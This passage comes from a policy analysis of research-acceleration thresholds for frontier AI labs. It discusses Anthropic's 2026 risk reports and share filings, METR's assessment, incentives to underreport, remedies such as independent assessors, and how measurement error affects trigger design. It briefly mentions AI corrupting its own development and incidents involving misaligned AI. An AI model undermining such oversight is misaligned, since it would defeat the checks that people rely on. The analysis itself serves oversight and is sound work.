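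Measurement error widens the range of speedups the company has an incentive to underreport, because nobody can prove that a reported 1.9x is wrong if the evidence is consistent with anything from 1.5x to 2.8x. If that cuts *k* to a quarter of its value, the limit doubles to 0.8, and the company would gain by underreporting any true speedup up to 2.8x.

### Choices that look honest and move the result

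Each of these choices has a respectable technical argument on both sides.

| Choice | Lowers the figure | Raises the figure | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fast past period | A slow past period | 1.5x to 2.4x for the invented company measured against four baselines |
| Benchmarks and analysis | Assumptions that flatten the recent trend | Assumptions that steepen it | 1.1x to 2.9x in METR's assessment |
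| Models included | Every developer's models | The company's own, with unreleased ones | 1.4x or 1.9x in METR's assessment |
| Survey wording | Asking about the value of work | Asking about speed | Medians of 1.4x to 2x, or 3x, in METR's survey |
| Attribution | Treating extra compute as a separate cause | Crediting AI with compute bought because of AI | AI's share is under half, or about 80% |
| Timing | Closing the period before a strong model | Closing it just after | One 6-point jump can make a steady year look like 1.5x |
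| Rounding | "Less than 2" | "About 2" | Both describe 1.97 |

Three small choices that each lower the result by 10% turn 2.4x into 1.75x. Analysts who check unwelcome results for mistakes more carefully than welcome ones will produce the same drift without planning to. Anthropic rechecked only the more alarming answers in its February staff survey, which could have biased the result in this way, whatever the reason for the decision.

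### Anthropic's reports and filings in 2026

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on the 14th, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the comparison is with the speed of the same work without AI. Anthropic concluded that it had not met its threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

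METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate there just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

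METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

The public wording was true of the central estimate and signalled some doubt, but it left out that Anthropic thought a doubling plausible, which is much more informative than "less confident". Readers could learn this only when METR published its review on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks later. At twice the old pace, a company makes about five and a half months of normal progress in that time.

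Anthropic's share filing went through three versions in about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 says it based this on internal estimates and expectations for future models. It also wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic removed that sentence in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, and said it had determined that it met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who follow the company's safety pages would have missed news it had given prospective shareholders.

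The documents don't show that Anthropic played down its speedup while a high figure meant extra duties, then played it up when it had shares to sell, though the sequence could be read that way. A company with an honest estimate just under 2 in July, and several stronger models by November, would have written much the same things. US securities law also requires a company selling shares to disclose material risks, so its lawyers would have wanted a warning in the filing whether or not it pleased investors. Anthropic also let METR publish both the 1.97 figure and the criticism of its wording, which a company intent on hiding its speedup would have had reason to block.

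### Redaction as an incentive problem

Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa summarises a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is "hard to say exactly". He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the withheld details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

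This argument is reasonable and partly about safety, since publishing methods for faster research would spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. But a company that wanted to hide an awkward figure could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell the difference. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and said that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

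The problem also gets worse as the speedup grows. Competitors would gain more from seeing a method that accelerates research more, so the case for redacting it is stronger. Public evidence will therefore tend to be most limited when the speedup is near the threshold.

### Behaviour near numerical lines in other fields

French labour law imposes many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that the cost of these duties is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Even this fairly modest cost has a large effect at the 50-employee threshold. In 2000, 416 firms in the paper's data had 49 employees and only 160 had 50.

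Some of those firms stayed small, and others probably just reported that they had. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, at the French statistics office, found in 2010 that the drop at 50 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in tax returns, where firms state their own headcount. An AI company that slows its research to stay at 1.9x has done roughly what the threshold's designers hoped for, but one that reports 1.9x when its actual speedup is higher has defeated the threshold's purpose.

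Bunching of this kind should be easier with speedups than with employees, because an inspector can count employees. It would also be much harder to detect, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, while economists can see the French pattern in data on thousands of firms. A single report of 1.97 is no evidence of underreporting, since a company whose true figure is 1.97 would report the same number.

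Car makers learned to do well on a fixed test. *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, found that new European cars in 2001 emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests, and that the gap had grown to 42% by 2015. Much of this was legal. For example, regulators accepted a maker's declared figure as long as the measured one was no more than 4% higher. Volkswagen went further and installed software that detected the test. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

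The analogy with legal test-tuning is close for any trigger based on benchmarks, because developers already use benchmarks to guide training. The analogy with Volkswagen is weaker, because nobody has shown that a developer falsified a speedup. Car makers also always wanted a low emissions figure, while an AI company that does badly on benchmarks loses customers. An AI company that wanted to hide a speedup would therefore lose less business by leaving its best internal models out of the calculation than by making its public models look worse.

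Banks have lowered their reported leverage by moving assets off their books just before reporting dates. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, found that dealers belonging to non-US banks removed about $170 billion of assets this way at the end of each quarter. Many of those banks had to report their leverage only for the last day of the quarter, whereas US banks reported a quarterly average. Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy examiner found that the bank had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of one quarter in 2008, which lowered its reported leverage from 13.9 to 12.1.

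A trend over a year of models is harder to distort this way than a balance on one day, but the cut-off date still matters. A model that Anthropic's staff began using on 16 July would have fallen outside the August report. A company that could choose the date might choose one just before a strong model was ready, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did so.

### Remedies and their limits

Outside assessors are most useful when they can compare what a company says privately with what it publishes, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much their independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that when factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates,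 when 59% actually did. The researchers then assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes part of the conflict of interest. But Anthropic still decides which assessors get access, and it could decline individual requests for data. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and a company could choose one who was already lenient.

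The terms of access also vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed that review, which covered another part of the August report, although Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions. For the assessment of acceleration, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The second arrangement is better for a trigger, because a company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome finding without the public knowing. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full evidence. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting applies much less to a government that keeps the material confidential.

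**A fixed protocol** that settles the baseline, index, models and rounding in advance would remove most of the choices in the table. Anterola and colleagues' rule does much of this. But a fixed test encourages companies to tune for it, as carmakers did, and benchmarks become less useful over time and need replacing, so someone must keep making choices. The EU responded to the emissions gap by adding tests on public roads from 2017. The equivalent here would be for an assessor to recalculate the speedup with benchmarks that the company had not seen.

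If a company reports a range instead of a single figure, it gains almost nothing by rounding its estimate down. If Anthropic's estimate of 1.97x was as noisy as METR's later estimate, there was about a 46% chance, ignoring all other evidence, that the true figure was above 2x. Lowering a central estimate from 2.02x to 1.98x would move it below a 2x threshold, but would reduce the chance that the true figure is above 2x only from about 52% to 48%. Companies could respond by reporting ranges so wide that they commit to nothing. And if duties begin at a certain chance, such as 50%, that chance becomes the new threshold.

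California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report a violation of the act, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. These measures work better against outright deception, such as deleting data, than against a series of defensible choices, which an employee may not recognise as wrong. Employees who own shares in the company may also lose money by speaking up.

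SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is trivial for a company with $131 billion on hand. Liability for a false share filing can be far larger, and investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but it covers only what the filing tells investors. Neither law would easily penalize a company for reporting a speedup of 1.97 as "less than 2", because the statement is true. A better rule would require a company to disclose any analysis it had taken seriously that put it over the threshold. That rule would have required the public August report to include the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2.

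**Mild first consequences.** All the remedies so far raise *k* by making shading harder or more costly. Policymakers can also lower *K*, the cost of crossing the threshold. A threshold that first brings in outside assessors and more frequent reporting, and leaves any halt to a later decision, gives the company less to avoid. In the example above, cutting *K* to a quarter of its value halves the range of speedups at which a company would gain by shading, from 2x–2.4x to 2x–2.2x.

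Mild consequences also provide less protection, and a stricter threshold at a higher speedup will create its own temptation to misreport, though the assessors would already be inside the company by then. Anthropic declared its threshold met under a policy that stopped nothing automatically. One case can't show that this made the declaration easier, but a company facing OpenAI's halt would have had much more to lose by declaring its threshold met.

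## Choosing the number under measurement error

Even a company that reports its speedup honestly can only report an estimate, which may cross the threshold when the true speedup has not. If a company's true speedup is 1.5x and its threshold is 2x, a measurement as uncertain as METR's assessment of Anthropic could set off a false alarm about one time in eight.

### The chance of being past each threshold

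METR put Anthropic's capability speedup at about 2x and, as Bot Mutiny reports, would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. METR gave no probability for that range. Suppose that it is a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true speedup is above 3x and a 5% chance that it is below 1.3x. Suppose also that errors are proportional, so the estimate is as likely to be 1.5 times too high as 1.5 times too low. Then

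chance that the speedup exceeds *m* = Φ(ln(2/*m*) / *w*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *w* is the standard deviation of the error on a log scale. If 1.3x to 3x is a 90% range, *w* is about 0.25, compared with 0.42 for a 68% range and 0.62 for a 50% range.

| Threshold | If 1.3x to 3x is a 90% range | If it is a 68% range | If it is a 50% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 87% | 75% | 68% |
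| 2x | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3x | 5% | 17% | 26% |
| 5x | 0.02% | 1% | 7% |
| 10x | Almost nil | Almost nil | 0.5% |

The chance of exceeding 2x stays at 50% however wide the range is, because 2x is the central estimate. Better data would settle whether the speedup exceeds 2x only by moving the estimate away from 2x or narrowing the range around a slightly different figure. The chance of exceeding 3x depends on the width of the range, and is five times as high in the last column as in the first.

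"Would not be surprised" sounds less confident than a 90% range. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason to prefer a wider distribution. But the 50% reading implies a 13% chance that Anthropic's progress has slowed, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark data. The 68% reading may be the most sensible of the three.

The same estimate gives very different results for thresholds on algorithms. If algorithms supply half of progress, Davidson's 2x warning level corresponds to a capability speedup of 1.5x, and his 3x danger level to one of 2x. On the 90% reading, there is an 87% chance that Anthropic's algorithmic progress exceeds his warning level and a 50% chance that it exceeds his danger level. His full warning condition is three years' progress in 18 months. Anthropic's faster pace had lasted only about a year by October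 2026, so to meet it, algorithms would have had to improve at 2.5x or more during that year. The chance that they did is about 70%.

Counting only the speedup caused by AI lowers the chance that Anthropic has exceeded its own threshold. If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace, Anthropic would be working about 1.7x as fast as it would at present without AI. With the same proportional error, the chance that this speedup exceeds 2x is 24%, compared with 50% for the speedup over its past pace.

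These figures also leave out what people believed before METR's report. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose someone began with an estimate of 1.2x and a 90% range of 0.8x to 1.8x, then saw METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9x. Combining the two gives about 1.7x and an 8% chance of exceeding 2x, while the benchmark estimate alone gives just under 40%. METR had other evidence that it couldn't publish, so a sceptic should probably raise their estimate further than this. But two reasonable people can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold, even given the same measurement.

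### What counts as crossing

A trigger needs a firing rule, which specifies how sure someone must be that the speedup is above the threshold. The next table applies five such rules to METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). The last column assumes that later estimates have the same proportional error.

| The alarm goes off when | Does a 2x threshold go off at 1.9x? | Central estimate needed to set it off |
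|---|---|---|
| The lower bound reaches 2x | No | 2.5x |
| The central estimate reaches 2x | No, narrowly | 2x |
| The chance of exceeding 2x is at least one in three | Yes | 1.8x |
| The chance of exceeding 2x is at least one in ten | Yes | 1.6x |
| The upper bound reaches 2x | Yes | 1.4x |

Switching from the lower bound to the upper bound has almost as much effect as halving the threshold. A policy that sets the threshold at "2x" without specifying which bound must reach it could therefore mean anything from about 1.4x to 2.5x.

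Anthropic and METR in effect used different rules for when the warning should trigger for the August report. Anthropic used its central estimate, which was just below 2, while METR asked whether the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

The published triggers don't specify a confidence level for the size of the speedup. Anthropic and Davidson use "plausible" only for AI's role in causing the speedup. Anterola and colleagues compare a single calculated ratio with the threshold of 5 and don't allow for error in either direction.

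A lower-bound rule rewards poor measurement, because a company could delay the warning by collecting less data. If an estimate of 2x had an interval of 1.3x to 3x, then at the same relative uncertainty the estimate would have to reach 3.1x before the lower bound reached 2x. Under an upper-bound rule, more uncertainty triggers the warning sooner, so the company has a reason to measure well.

The right confidence level depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed one costs *M*, sounding the alarm is worthwhile when the chance *p* of being above the threshold satisfies

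*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

An unnecessary outside review does less harm than missing a real doubling. If missing the doubling would be nine times as bad, a review should start when the chance of a doubling reaches 10%. An unnecessary halt could cost a company billions of dollars. If that were as bad as missing the doubling, a halt should start only when the chance reaches 50%. A single threshold can therefore trigger different responses at different probabilities.

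Checking more often produces more false alarms. Davidson recommends that companies measure their software progress every two months. If a company's true speedup is 1.5x and each check has an independent error with a *w* of 0.25, the six checks in a year have a 56% chance of producing at least one reading above 2x. The risk is lower under Davidson's rule because each check covers the previous 18 months, so successive checks share most of their data and errors.

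### Setting the threshold below the danger level

A threshold should be lower than the speedup people actually fear, because the estimate may be too low and the speedup may grow before anyone responds. A simple rule is

threshold = danger level / (error factor × growth during the delay)

If the speedup doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) during a delay of *d* months. An error factor of 1.5 covers the gap between METR's central estimate and the top of its range.

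The table uses delays of four and twelve months. Four months is roughly the time between 15 July, when the period covered by Anthropic's August report ended, and METR's published review of the report. Twelve months also allows some time to build safeguards.

| Danger level | Delay | Threshold if the speedup doubles yearly | Threshold if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4 months | 1.6x | 1.3x |
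| 3x | 12 months | 1x | 0.5x |
| 10x | 4 months | 5.3x | 4.2x |
| 10x | 12 months | 3.3x | 1.7x |

A threshold of 1x or less means that no speedup alarm could give enough warning, so preparation would have to begin before AI sped up research at all. Anyone who thinks that 3x is dangerous and that safeguards take a year to build should therefore not wait for a measured speedup.

Davidson sets the alarm at 2x and the danger level at 3x, which leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5. That is enough to cover either an error as large as METR's or, if the speedup doubles yearly, a delay of about seven months, but not both. He was writing in March 2025, before anyone had measured a speedup at this level.

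A trigger should allow for measurement error in either the threshold or the firing rule, but not both. With an error factor of 1.5, a trigger fires at a reading of 2x whether it compares the central estimate with a 2x threshold or the upper bound with a 3x threshold. Comparing the upper bound with a 2x threshold would allow for the error twice, and the trigger would fire at a reading of 1.33x.

### How far apart the steps of a ladder should be

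Some triggers have several steps, each with heavier duties than the last. If the ratio between two steps is smaller than the error factor, a company on one step will often appear to be on the other. For example, the ratio between 1.5x and 2x is 1.33. If we treat METR's range as a 90% range, a company truly at 1.5x has a 13% chance of measuring above 2x, and a company truly at 2x has the same chance of measuring below 1.5x.

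Steps at 1.5x, 3x and 10x avoid most of this confusion. A company whose true speedup is 1.5x would measure above 3x only about 0.3% of the time, and a company at 3x would almost never measure above 10x. An interval as wide as METR's can still barely include both 1.5x and 3x, so an assessor may be unable to rule out either step, even though the central estimate is rarely on the wrong one.

The steps also have to be far enough apart to allow for the time an assessment takes. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a company's speedup doubles every six months, it rises from 1.5x to 2x in about that time, so the company would reach the second step as the assessors finished checking the first. Going from 1.5x to 3x would take six months, and going from 3x to 10x would take more than ten months.

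Staff surveys may overstate researcher uplift by a factor of up to 2.5, so thresholds that rely on them need to be spaced more than 2.5 times apart. Thresholds of 3x and 10x meet that requirement, but 1.5x and 3x are too close together.

### The case for about 1.5x

None of the published triggers described so far is set at 1.5x, so the case for it has to be constructed. It follows quite directly from Davidson's danger level. A 3x danger level gives a threshold of 1.6x after allowing for METR's error and a four-month delay, if the speedup doubles yearly. At the growth rates in the table, an alarm at 1.5x would also leave six months to a year before the speedup reaches 3x.

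The main difficulty is that benchmark scores may take 12 to 18 months to reveal a speedup of 1.5x, by which time it could be much larger. Proponents of a 1.5x threshold could reply that an early alarm doesn't need strong evidence if it only brings in assessors. With a one-in-ten firing rule, an alarm set at 1.5x would go off well before anyone could confirm the speedup.

Anthropic has probably passed 1.5x already, so an alarm set at 1.5x would no longer be early there, though it could still be early at other developers. METR's estimate for all developers' models is 1.4x. If that estimate is as uncertain as the one for Anthropic on the 90% reading, the chance that the true multiple exceeds 1.5x is about 39%.

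A more basic objection is that duties light enough to start at 1.5x may be worth having without waiting for any warning threshold. IFP recommends that companies share data on research automation now, partly because this would be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. A low threshold is still useful for deciding which companies to assess first when an organisation lacks the resources to assess them all continuously. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

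A speedup of 1.5x is much harder to defend as the point at which to slow research. IFP thinks that even deliberately paced automated research might improve AI much faster than it improves today. Its report predates METR's finding, but that view is hard to reconcile with a slowdown at 1.5x.

### The case for 2x to 3x

Anthropic's threshold and both of Davidson's numbers fall in this range. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) also asked experts and superforecasters about a threefold acceleration, but as a forecasting question rather than a trigger. The study proposed that a hypothetical panel of experts judge the acceleration by comparing the economic value of models, using benchmarks and other investigations. It proposed this because an older measure, how well a model predicts text, misses the improvements from reasoning training.

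A speedup in this range is large enough to measure but may still leave some time to act. Benchmark scores can reveal a 3x speedup in about half a year, and a doubling is easy to explain to people outside the field.

The proposals agree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. If algorithms account for half of progress, Anthropic's threshold for whole models would be reached at the speed where Davidson thinks the danger begins. Supporters of a number in this range should therefore decide what to measure before choosing the number.

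Another disadvantage of 2x for Anthropic is that the current estimate is almost exactly there. Whether the alarm goes off then depends on the firing rule, and people who want a particular answer can argue for the rule that produces it. A 3x threshold on whole models would avoid this for now, since even the widest reading of METR's range gives only about a one-in-four chance that Anthropic has passed it. But it would lose much of the warning time, and if the danger level is also 3x, it would leave no safety margin.

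Experience so far suggests that what a company does when it reaches the threshold matters as much as the number. After declaring its 2x threshold met on 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner, and promised further reports. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists the July version as current. A company at 2x can use the warning only if it has already decided what to do next.

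### The case for 5x to 10x

OpenAI uses 5x, and Anterola and colleagues propose 5x as a common floor. They argue that OpenAI's threshold requires more advanced AI than Anthropic's, so a company that accepts Anthropic's should have no trouble accepting OpenAI's as a minimum. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. This is a good argument that companies could agree on 5x quickly, but it doesn't show that 5x is safe.

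A high threshold is also very hard to cross by mistake. If a company measures 5x with a *w* of 0.25, there is a 98% chance that its true speedup is above 3x. Even if the baseline was poor or the model was lucky, research would still be moving very fast. People who doubt every estimate near 2x might accept an estimate of 5x, which matters if crossing the threshold triggers a halt.

The highest published trigger described so far is 5x, so the case for 10x has to be constructed. One could start from the scenarios that worry IFP most, in which a capability jump like Claude Mythos happens every week or even every day. Mythos Preview scored 9 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's capability index. At the old pace of about 16 points a year, one such jump a week would be a speedup of about 29x, and one a day would be about 200x. At 10x, such a jump would happen about every three weeks.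 Someone who thinks governments and defenders could cope with that pace might see no need to stop research earlier.

This argument assumes the speedup would stay at 10x. If it doubled every six months, it would reach 16x during a four-month delay between measurement and response. A company at 10x also makes ten months of normal progress each month, so it would make a lot of progress during even a short investigation. Under the safety-margin formula, the alarm for a 10x danger level is 5.3x or lower, or 3.3x or lower if safeguards take a year.

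Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test is backward-looking, because it measures progress made before the newest model was available to help. They think this makes the threshold conservative, meaning that every company should be willing to accept it. But it also makes the threshold less useful as a warning, because research may already have sped up further by the time a company measures 5x.

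A threshold of 5x or 10x could serve as the point at which research must stop, as long as assessors were brought in and work on safeguards began at a lower threshold.

### The case for a ladder

Of published work, Davidson's comes closest to arguing for a ladder. He writes that the risk of AI corrupting its own development begins well before a large speedup, and that protection should increase as AI contributes more. However, he attaches the main duties to a single pause. The ladder below is an invented example that applies his principle to capability speedups.

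| Step | Goes off when the chance of exceeding it is | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | At least 10% | Outside assessors get access, and the company measures progress every two months |
| 3x | At least one in three | Protection of model weights against states, and outside approval for decisions to speed up research |
| 10x | At least 50% | A halt until safeguards are ready |

The main strength of this ladder is that the same duties apply however one reads METR's range. There is a 68% to 87% chance that Anthropic has passed 1.5x, so the first set applies, and a 5% to 26% chance that it has passed 3x, so the second set doesn't yet. Adding a step at 2x that triggers at a 50% chance would bring back a result that could easily go either way.

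The most serious objection is that the middle duties may come too late. Davidson would require protection against theft and outside approval at his 2x warning sign, which corresponds to the bottom step here. Securing model weights can take more than a year, so a company that waited until the 3x step to start might be well past it before it finished. A better version would start building the safeguards at 1.5x and require them to be working by 3x.

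A sudden jump could also take a company past two steps at once. Both steps' duties would then apply immediately, but a rule can't make up for the lost preparation time. Davidson's second warning sign, a test of whether AI can do many research tasks on its own, is meant for this situation.

Davidson also suggests a speed limit, which could replace the top step. The company would work out how fast it could improve its models while still managing the risks, then commit to going no faster. It could raise the limit later, and could exceed it if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This avoids choosing between full speed and a complete stop. But the company would have to measure its speed continuously, and the exception for falling behind a competitor would be easy to abuse.

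### The case for no number

Google DeepMind's framework and IFP's proposals do not use a multiple. One argument for this is that speed may be the wrong thing to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

A company at 3x whose staff understand and check the work could have a smaller gap than one at 1.5x whose staff approve whatever the AI produces. Chan and colleagues suggest a possible warning sign: AI's use for high-stakes decisions and defects in its research both rise at the same time. A speedup multiple would not detect this combination.

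A speed threshold is still useful because some risks depend on how much time outsiders have to adapt, however well a company supervises its AI. Oversight measures also need thresholds, such as a maximum acceptable number of defects.

IFP gives examples of triggers based on particular dangers, without endorsing any of them. One is AI developing an efficient attack on a widely used encryption system such as RSA or AES. Another is AI helping to design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set cost, and a third is a series of incidents with misaligned AI whose combined harm passes a set level. People may find these triggers more convincing than research speed because they are closer to actual harm. But they give less warning, and the weapon and incident examples still require someone to choose a number.

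Tests of research ability could give earlier warning. Davidson suggests checking whether AI can do ten research tasks on its own, and a company might argue that AI unable to do five of them won't speed up progress much. He requires that it be "very implausible" for AI to fail the test and still make software progress three times as fast. This works like an upper-bound rule because the company has to rule out danger rather than prove it.

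If the AI passes but the company doubts it would speed up research much, Davidson would have the company pause and let a few employees try the AI in an experiment. If the company then decided to continue, it would review the decision every month for six months.

Milestones give warning too late if they are set too high. If the milestone is AI that can replace researchers, for example, progress could accelerate greatly before any model reaches it. Milestones can also miss a speedup when AI helps a little with everything but completes few tasks alone. Measuring the speedup would detect that case, but a test of research ability is better for detecting a sudden jump.

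Expert judgment has a different advantage, since assessors can consider evidence that no formula anticipated. METR's own figure of about 2x was such a judgment, based partly on interviews and unpublished data. But outsiders can't easily check these judgments, and a phrase like Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" leaves it unclear whether 1.5x is enough. Two assessors with the same estimate could reach opposite conclusions, and a company could choose the conclusion it preferred.
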